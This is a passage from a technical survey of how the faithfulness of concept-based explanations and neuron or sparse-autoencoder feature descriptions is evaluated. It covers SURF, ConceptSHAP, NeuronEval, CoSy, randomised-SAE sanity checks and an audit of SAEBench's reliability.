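Here $F(i)$ is the original score for image $i$ and $\hat F(i)$ is the rebuilt one. Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50 concepts per class on two ResNet50 networks, one for ImageNet and one for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Principal component analysis was the most faithful, with non-negative factorisation close behind. Clustering was the least faithful, because it allows only one concept at each position in the image. They still preferred non-negative factorisation, because its concepts did best in their experiments with people.

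They also suggest discarding the original final layers and using the approximate model itself. With at least 30 concepts, this reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent for either kind of factorisation. The explanation would then be exactly true of the model in use, but that model would no longer be the original network.

Yeh and colleagues describe a related measure, completeness, which is the extent to which the concept scores are enough to recover the prediction. Write $a_f$ for the network's accuracy, $a_c$ for the best accuracy anyone can reach from the concept scores alone, and $a_r$ for the accuracy of guessing:

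$$\eta = \frac{a_c-a_r}{a_f-a_r}.$$

If a ten-class network is 90 per cent accurate and predictions from the concepts alone can reach 70 per cent, completeness is $(0.7-0.1)/(0.9-0.1)=0.75$. Someone who has collected concepts for TCAV can take a low score as a sign that some are missing.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced ConceptSHAP, which divides the completeness score among the concepts by their Shapley values. If stripes alone have a completeness of 0.5, grass alone has 0.4, and both together have 0.75, then stripes add 0.5 when they are added first and 0.35 when they are added after grass. Their share is the average, 0.425, and grass gets the remaining 0.325.

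ConceptSHAP and TCAV can rank concepts differently without either being wrong. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) connect completeness, which ConceptSHAP is based on, with sufficiency, and TCAV with necessity. For example, "cat family" is necessary but not sufficient for a network that detects Persian cats, while "Persian cat" is sufficient but not necessary for a network that detects any member of the cat family.

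Their result for TCAV depends on strong assumptions. It covers only the final layer, uses the mean sensitivity instead of the share of positive sensitivities, and requires that the network predict the class only when the activations are almost parallel to its weights. For an error of at most 0.1, the angle would have to be under three degrees. Their "necessity" also measures only how strongly the concept is present when the network predicts the class. By that measure, asphalt would be highly necessary for "police van", yet ACE's TCAV scores showed it was unimportant.

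### A linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure is called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. They set three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation a reader would have to do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction.
- It should use the whole explanation, including the importances.
- The error should cover all of the network's outputs, and not only the predicted or correct class.

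By their account, the measures that came with ICE and ConceptSHAP meet none of these. Both measures rebuild the activations and run the network's own classifier on them, without using the importances. ConceptSHAP's measure also trains a small neural network to rebuild the activations.

SURF copies the form of the network's final layer. If $h$ is the list of activations that enters this layer and $f_i$ is the list of weights for class $i$, the class score, apart from a constant, is

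$$y_i = h\cdot f_i = \left(h\cdot\frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i\rVert}\right)\lVert f_i\rVert.$$

The bracket measures how far the activations point in a certain direction, and the length $\lVert f_i\rVert$ is a multiplier. The final layer therefore already looks like a concept-based explanation with one concept per class. SURF puts the explanation's own concepts and importances in place of the weights:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,P(h;V_i)_k.$$

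Here $P(h;V_i)_k$ is the image's score on the $k$th concept for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance. If a photograph scores 2 on stripes and 1 on grass, with importances of 3 and 0.5, the surrogate's zebra score is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 0.5 = 6.5$. The evaluator compares this with the network's actual zebra score, and does the same for every other class.

SURF reports two errors over a set of images $\mathcal{V}$ and $C$ classes:

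$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|C}\sum_{x}\sum_i |y_i-\hat y_i|,\qquad \mathrm{EMD}=\frac{1}{2|\mathcal V|}\sum_x\sum_i |p_i-\hat p_i|.$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) compares the raw class scores, or logits. The earth mover's distance (EMD) compares the probabilities $p_i$ and lies between 0 and 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both because an average over many logits can hide an error in the predicted class, while probabilities can hide errors in the other classes.

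### Randomising the explanation

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three whose ranking by faithfulness they knew. All three explained a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The first was perfectly faithful because it consisted of the final layer's own weights. The second kept the correct directions but gave them random importances, and the third had random directions and random importances. A sound measure of faithfulness should score each one worse than the one before.

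| Measure and score | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure, same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ICE's measure, rank correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure, same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| SURF, EMD | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

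The rank correlation compares the order in which the surrogate and the network rank the classes. ICE's measure gives a perfect result even with random importances because it does not use them. If an explanation listed "grass" as ten times as important as "stripes" when the reverse was true, the measure would not change.

ConceptSHAP's measure ranks the explanations in nearly the opposite order. Random concepts get 97.6 per cent, plausibly because a hundred or so random directions can preserve enough information for a trained network to work out the class. High completeness therefore doesn't show that the network being explained uses those concepts. The perfect explanation gets 9 per cent, although its concept scores contain everything needed to recover the logits, so the small network that does the rebuilding must have failed to learn how.

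SURF passes the check, but its error is zero by construction because the perfect explanation is a linear layer and SURF's surrogate has the same form.

The column for random importances also shows how much SURF depends on scale. The surrogate nearly always gets the top class right, yet its EMD is almost as bad as when everything is random. Suppose the network's logits for three classes are 10, 4 and 2, and an explanation's importances are correct except that they are all ten times too small. Its logits are then 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The order is still correct, but the top probability falls from 0.997 to 0.50, and the EMD is 0.50.

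### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds concepts with singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis. MCD represents each concept by a set of directions, and HU-MCD adds an image segmentation model to make the concepts easier to understand. The last row repeats the random explanation from the check.

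| Method | MAE | EMD | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Everything random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

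Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Four of them, including ICE, have a larger logit error than the random explanation, whose error is 3.17. The random explanation probably produces logits close to zero, in which case its error is roughly the average size of a logit. ICE's logits are off by more than that on average, although it gets the top class right 98.9 per cent of the time.

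Part of the reason is that ICE and most of the others find separate concepts for each class, using only images of that class. To compute the horse score for a zebra photograph, SURF has to apply concepts that the method fitted only to horses. ConceptSHAP and the SAE share their concepts across classes. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can fully account for the logits only by adding a residual that they cannot show to the user.

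Results on other tasks were also mixed. For a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD's surrogate agreed on 96.6 per cent of attributes and CRAFT's on 19.6 per cent. For a network that estimates age, the SAE's surrogate was wrong by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6.

Using more concepts didn't reliably make explanations more faithful. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one error measure. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although its inventors had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test.

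The low scores don't all mean the same thing, because SURF uses every importance as a multiplier. This suits ICE, whose importances at the final layer are the rates at which the concepts change the class score. CRAFT's importances are shares of variance. In the earlier example, where stripes contribute 3 and grass contributes 1, multiplying by 0.9 and 0.1 wouldn't rebuild the class score even though both indices are correct. Some of CRAFT's error may therefore come from a mismatch of units. Users may also take importances as weights, which would be a reason to relabel CRAFT's numbers but wouldn't show that they are false.

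A larger limit is that SURF works only at the final layer, where the network's remaining computation is a readable weighted sum. Failing there is a bad sign for a method, but passing would reveal little about how the earlier layers recognise stripes. People often apply TCAV to those earlier layers, which Kumar and Ahuja leave to future work. SURF also doesn't measure whether an explanation is informative. Its perfect explanation has one concept for zebras, the direction the network uses for "zebra". Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF alongside a test of whether people understand the concepts.

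### Finding a concept and weighing it

The randomisation check separates the choice of concepts from the importance assigned to each. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) had already argued for treating these as two steps. If a network represents the grass around a St Bernard in a photograph, a method that reconstructs the network's activations well will find the concept "grass", even if the network doesn't need grass to recognise the breed.

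They treat the weighing of concepts as an attribution problem, with concepts in place of pixels. This lets them apply Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and similar methods to concept scores, and adapt the usual deletion and insertion tests. At the final layer, the class score rebuilt from the concepts is

$$y = \sum_k u_k\,(v_k\cdot w) + b,$$

where $v_k$ is a concept's direction and $w$ and $b$ are the class's weights and constant. Setting concept $k$ to zero lowers the score by exactly $u_k(v_k\cdot w)$. Suppose stripes have a score of 2 and $v\cdot w=1$, and a collar has a score of 0.1 and $v\cdot w=5$. Deleting the stripes costs 2 and deleting the collar costs 0.5. The derivative that TCAV uses is only $v\cdot w$, so it would rank the collar higher.

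Fel and colleagues prove that four methods, including Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, always give the best possible ranking of concepts in these tests at the final layer. This is a reason to prefer them to TCAV's derivative for explaining a single photograph. But the theorem applies to activations rebuilt from the concepts, and if these poorly match the network's own activations, a perfect ranking may not describe the network. The theorem also assumes that zero is the right baseline. It doesn't cover the earlier blocks of a ResNet50, where the importance methods generally did worse.

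The concepts also vary with the images used to find them. Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the most similar concepts and compared their directions. For ResNet50, the instability was 0.08 with clustering, 0.14 with non-negative factorisation and 0.38 with principal components. If these figures are one minus the cosine, 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees. The comparison favours clustering and non-negative factorisation because their vectors have no negative entries, so they can't point in opposite directions and tend to be similar anyway.

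TCAV's vectors depend on the example pictures chosen to represent a concept, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found. Using more random pictures makes the vectors more stable, as Wenkmann and Garreau showed, but doesn't remove this dependence. Vectors from different layers can be compared only by their effects, because each layer has its own activation space.

### Concepts that aren't in the picture

A concept's name can be wrong even when its vector and weight are right. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested for this problem in post-hoc concept bottleneck models. To build one, a developer takes a trained network, learns a vector for each named concept, and trains a new final layer that predicts the class from the concept values alone. Because this layer makes the predictions, its weights are faithful to the new model by construction.

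Aysel and colleagues built such a model from a ResNet-18 for the CUB bird photographs, which have labels for 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. For each photograph, they multiplied each concept's value by its weight for the predicted species and ranked the concepts by the result. The top concept was present in only 55.4 per cent of correctly classified photographs and in 49.3 per cent of the whole test set. For example, the top concept for an American redstart, which has a black throat, was "white throat".

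When concepts were ranked by value alone, the top one was present in 84.3 per cent of the test photographs. So the concept vectors often detect something real, and most of the problems appear when the ranking also uses the weights. This fits what Fel and colleagues and Kumar and Ahuja found by other methods, that good concepts don't guarantee a good account of what matters to the model.

Some of the absent concepts may appear in an explanation because their absence supports the prediction. For example, if "white throat" has a value of −2, meaning the bird lacks one, and a weight of −1.5, it adds 3 to the species' score. The arithmetic is correct, but a user who reads only "white throat" will think the bird has one.

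The researchers also mapped where each concept was active and checked whether the map covered the right body part. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna et al., 2025) treats such a map as a type of explanation separate from how the concept relates to the class.

| Share of the image counted as active | Top concept's body part inside it | Expected from a randomly placed region |
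|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The expected figures are correct only if a body part is equally likely to be anywhere in the image. Birds are usually near the middle of a photograph, so even the small advantage over chance may overstate how well the maps work. The map for "grey leg" on one nuthatch covered the whole body. Aysel and colleagues suspect that correlated features are part of the cause, as when a network detects hooves by the grass and four-legged shape that usually appear with them.

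Aysel and colleagues also compared the model's weights with annotators' descriptions of each species, and found a cosine similarity of −0.63 for "black eye colour". This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a weight can be correct without matching an accurate description. If most species have black eyes, for example, that feature does little to tell them apart and may not need a positive weight. The researchers present their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is.

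### Testing the tests in a language model

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, borrowed methods from psychology to test the measures themselves. They used 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. To measure faithfulness, they changed the activations and recorded the effect on the output. Some measures nudge the activations slightly in the concept's direction $v$. Others remove the concept entirely:

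$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

The new activations $h'$ have no component along $v$ and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old ones. The effect could be a change in the score of the correct or predicted next word, in the model's training loss, or in the whole distribution over next words.

A measure counted as reliable if it gave nearly the same results when repeated and when applied to different portions of the text, with a threshold of 0.9 for each. Four measures failed this test. One was a faithfulness measure that combined nudging with the training loss. The other three, including a score produced by a language model, measured readability, or how easily people can understand a concept.

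Li and colleagues estimated that the six remaining faithfulness measures had an average correlation of about 0.5 with each other. In two of the pairs, the measures differ only in whether they use the correct or the predicted next word, and without those pairs the average is 0.40. Removing a concept and measuring the loss had a correlation of only 0.13 with nudging the concept and measuring the predicted word, lower than its correlation of 0.27 with a readability measure. So evaluators who use different faithfulness measures may disagree considerably about which concepts are faithful, even if both measures are reliable.

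Correlations between faithfulness and readability ranged from 0 to 0.3, so concepts that people find easy to understand are not much more likely to affect the output. This agrees with Kumar and Ahuja's finding that many visually compelling methods score badly on SURF, but the two studies define faithfulness differently. Li and colleagues measure the size of a concept's effect, so a concept with little influence gets a low score even if an explanation correctly lists it as unimportant, whereas the explanation would get credit under SURF.

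They also compared TCAV, SAE features and neurons on the measures that passed. TCAV did best and neurons did worst, but TCAV's result came from a single concept, harmful questions, which the researchers chose, while the SAE features and neurons were random samples.

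## Whether descriptions of neurons and learned features are accurate

Describing a unit as "striped" implies that it is active on inputs with stripes and inactive on inputs without them. An evaluator can check this without knowing how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

In their NeuronEval framework, Oikarinen and colleagues reduce checking a description to comparing two vectors. The activation vector $a$ records how active the unit is on each input in a probe dataset. The concept vector $c$ records whether each input fits the description, either as a yes or no or as a probability. A metric turns the two vectors into one score.

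The values in the concept vector can come from human raters, existing labels or a model's predictions. An evaluator can also generate new inputs from the description and use the description as their label. Oikarinen and colleagues show that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies, including Network Dissection, fit this form.

### Six animals and a pet neuron

Their example uses pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on only the first three, so $a = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The right description is "pet". The concept vector for "dog" is $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$, and the one for "animal" is all ones.

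With vectors of ones and zeros, recall and precision are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{a\cdot c}{\sum_i a_i},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{a\cdot c}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

Recall is the share of the inputs activating the neuron that fit the description. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. IoU is the overlap score from Network Dissection, calculated here over pictures instead of pixels. The table gives these four scores and the correlation, all calculated from the same vectors.

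| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Undefined |

The description "animal" has perfect recall, although half the animals don't activate the neuron. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, although each leaves out some of the pictures that activate the neuron. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU and F1. Correlation is undefined for "animal" because that description fits every picture, so it can't distinguish the pictures that activate the neuron from those that don't.

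A description can have an IoU of 0.5 because it is twice as broad as it should be or because it covers only half of what activates the unit. Reporting precision and recall alongside the IoU distinguishes these cases.

### Why the most active inputs aren't enough

Perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people the images that most activate a unit and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this amounts to measuring recall. People don't see the images on which the unit is inactive, so they would accept the description "animal" even if the unit didn't respond to bears, monkeys or flamingos.

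Adding some random inputs often fails to expose a description that is too broad. Bills and colleagues correlated a language model neuron's predicted and actual activations on a set of passages, half of which strongly activated the neuron and half of which were random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 passages from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.2 per cent of all passages, and a description fits those passages plus an equal number on which the neuron is inactive. The 25 random passages will include at least one of these extra passages in about 5 per cent of samples. In the rest, the broad description gets the same score as the correct one.

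This would explain why Huang and colleagues had earlier found relatively low F1 scores for descriptions from Bills and colleagues that had very high correlation scores.

Evaluators use the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron or feature partly because rare concepts are hard to find in random samples. If a concept appears in one image in 10,000, people would have to label about 10,000 random images to find one example.

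### Adding and removing labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two errors in the pet example into tests for metrics. Each test starts with a unit and its correct concept labels, then changes the labels in a way that should lower the metric's score. The missing labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the concept is about twice as common, which imitates a description that is too broad.

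Each test measures the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric must exceed 90 per cent on both tests, for real units in vision and language models and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The table shows the results for real units.

| Metric | Missing labels: score falls | Extra labels: score falls | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
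| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision at every level of recall. Of the 18 metrics tested, the five marked "Yes" passed, two had inconclusive results, and 11 failed.

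Most failures happen with rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 100,000 images, and the extra labels test adds 10 wrong labels to the 10 right ones. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the unit agree, falls only from 1 to 0.9999, because the unit is inactive and the label absent on nearly every image. This matters most for SAEs, because they are trained so that each feature is rarely active.

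The extra labels test adds random labels, whereas a real description that is too broad would cover related things. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with real broader categories and got nearly the same results.

They also compared the metrics on neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, each of which stands for a named class. They used each metric to score every neuron-concept pair and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC at 0.84. F1 and IoU both got 0.81, since they always rank pairs in the same order, and recall got 0.67.

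Precision scored 0.80 in this comparison, almost as high as IoU, despite failing the missing labels test. A metric that fails to reject nearly correct concepts can evidently still reject plainly wrong ones, and most of the wrong concepts for a "zebra" neuron are as unrelated as "teapot". Oikarinen and colleagues also have doubts about cosine similarity, which is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

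Neurons in hidden layers are harder to describe because many are polysemantic. If a neuron responds to lawns and bicycles, the description "lawn" is too narrow and would have high precision, low recall and moderate IoU. No single-concept description could do much better, so a low score may be due to the neuron rather than the method that produced the description.

### Testing a description with generated images

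Few datasets have labels for open-ended descriptions such as "striped fabric in sunlight", so Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate images that match the description. They also object to judging descriptions by the images that activate a neuron most, because these show only the extreme end of its behaviour.

CoSy has three steps. A text-to-image model draws pictures from the description, 50 in the main experiments. The evaluator runs these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and averages the neuron's activation map into one number per image. The two sets of numbers are then compared by two scores:

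$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[a_i<b_j],\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_a}.$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the activations on the control photographs and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ are those on the generated pictures. AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more, so a useless description scores about 0.5. MAD is the difference between the two averages divided by $s_a$, the standard deviation of the control activations.

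Kopf and colleagues tested whether the scores separate correct descriptions from random ones, using 50 output neurons, whose classes are known, in each of four networks. For ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 with the correct class and 0.47 with a random one, and the average MADs were 6.46 and −0.11. They also found that generated pictures activated the class neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily.

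They then scored three methods on 50 random neurons in a late layer of each of six networks. One of them, INVERT, labels a neuron with the dataset label that the neuron detects best.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
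| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The numbers are average AUCs. This gives INVERT an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC, and on MAD it scored below CLIP-Dissect for all the convolutional networks. MILAN did little better than chance. Some of its descriptions were phrases like "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which an image generator can't draw well. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable anyway. That is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", because a neuron in an early layer might well respond to white areas. Kopf and colleagues also found that all the methods they tested scored lower in early layers.

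CoSy's check with random descriptions is easier than the tests in NeuronEval, and both of CoSy's scores fail the missing labels test. Suppose the pet neuron is equally active on every dog and cat and inactive on everything else, and 2 per cent of the control photographs show pets. Generated images of dogs activate the neuron more than the other 98 per cent of the controls do, so "dog" has an AUC of 0.98, the same as "pet". The neuron's response to cats lowers the score for "dog" only through the few cats among the controls.

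Oikarinen and colleagues argue that any evaluation based on generated inputs has this bias, because the evaluator knows the labels only for the inputs generated from the description. They advise against relying on such tests alone. CoSy does catch descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron responds only to pets but is described as responding to animals, many of the generated animals won't activate it. A check of the most active images has the opposite weakness, since it can miss descriptions that are too broad. *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer method of describing neurons, still uses CoSy as a benchmark, although the method generates images of concepts in a similar way.

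### SAEs with random parts

An accurate description of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature isn't evidence that the network under study has that feature. The SAE is a second network, and its features could reflect its own design or the text it was trained on more than they reflect the network under study.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good benchmark scores show that training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the network's own features. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. They set some of the encoder's or decoder's parameters at random, trained the rest as usual on the same data, and ran the usual benchmarks. If good scores do show that training has found the network's own features, these partly random SAEs should score much lower than fully trained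 ones.

They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions are random and never change. The SAE can learn only when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random, so each feature responds to a random pattern in the activations. Training sets only the threshold for activity and the decoder.

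Most of the experiments use 73,728 features for one middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. One benchmark, interpretability, has GPT-4o-mini describe a feature from up to 15 passages that strongly activate it. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then uses the description to judge which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of them do, and the score is the accuracy of these judgments. Another benchmark, sparse probing, measures how well the single most relevant feature identifies a concept such as a person's profession, where chance is 0.5. A third, causal editing, swaps feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language Parisians speak.

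The baselines scored close to the fully trained SAEs on all three benchmarks, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But each baseline score comes from the best baseline for that benchmark, and no single baseline did that well on all three. The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

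| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baseline SAEs that had part of their training blocked. Across two language models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, and they were better at reconstruction in all 30. These results don't quite support the paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, but the baselines still scored surprisingly high on the benchmarks.

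How surprising this is depends on the baseline. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, which is all that the interpretability and sparse probing metrics measure. Causal editing uses the decoder's directions, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.55 when the decoder was frozen.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions being able to match a given true feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$, because the feature would need a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction, which is extremely unlikely in 2,304 dimensions. But a direction can learn much of a feature without matching it exactly. If a true feature $f$ is at right angles to a random starting direction $d_0$, as two random directions nearly are in a space this large, then the direction $0.8\,d_0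 + 0.6\,f$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. An unrelated direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31, causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64.

The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for descriptions, because chance determines what its features respond to. About 30 per cent of them still had an interpretability score above 0.7. One possible reason, which Korznikov and colleagues suggest for sparse probing, is that among tens of thousands of features, some will track any given concept by chance. The interpretability test is also lenient. Half its passages activate the feature and the rest are random, so it seldom detects that a description is too broad, for the same reason as in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

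### Recovering features that are known in advance

A language model's true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with any SAE feature was above 0.8.

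When all the true features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. One of the three, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

Features in real networks vary greatly in how often they are active, so a second version made the most common feature active on about 6 per cent of data points and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four types then explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features and TopK recovered 43 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

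This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, since the evaluators knew the true features and most of the SAEs missed them. It is weaker evidence about how many features SAEs miss in practice, because the artificial features occur independently of each other and real ones don't. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

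### Random networks and a reply

Another experiment randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on language models of various sizes with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on normal models.

Features from a random model can't reflect anything it learned, but they can still reflect the text, because different words produce different activations even in a random network. A feature that is active on words beginning with "w" would be easy to describe in either a random or a trained model.

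Some SAE researchers replied on Twitter to the result about random models, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who helped create SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, they accept the result as valid but think that the procedure for writing and scoring descriptions partly explains it.

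If they are right, the scores are at least partly at fault, and SAEs may be better than the experiment suggests. The critics hold a similar view. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Both sides would agree that a high average interpretability score is poor evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned.

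### An audit of the SAE benchmarks

SAEBench also has a more everyday use, which is to decide between two designs of SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether six of its benchmarks are fit for that. (Chanin is one of SAEBench's authors as well.) Besides interpretability, causal editing and sparse probing, the audit covers three others:

- **sae-probes** is a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five datasets.
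- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the features most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and measures whether a classifier for that class suffers more than classifiers for related classes.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away.

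For the last two, the evaluator has to choose how many features to remove.

#### Repeating the same measurement

Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores was noise in the benchmark. He used the size of that noise to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores would have to be, if each were tested once, for the difference to be reliable at the 95 per cent level.

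| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP with 50 features, a single run could distinguish two SAEs only if one scored almost twice as high as the other. A gap of 0.03 on sparse probing, like the one between Korznikov and colleagues' best random baseline and the trained SAE, is too small to establish with one run of each, though the same gap on interpretability would be large enough. The limits in the table come from a different SAE for the same model, so they are only a guide.

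#### Scores during training

An SAE should get better as it trains, so its benchmark scores should rise. Chanin trained four SAEs of clearly different designs and ran the benchmarks at 28 points during training. With 500 features removed, the TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs with 10 features removed, which is a standard setting.

He then tried a harder comparison, between four variants of one design, Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The variants differed only in the number of levels, and he trained each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores showed a difference between the variants that he could confidently separate from chance. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, two are settings of sae-probes, and one is the overall causal editing score.

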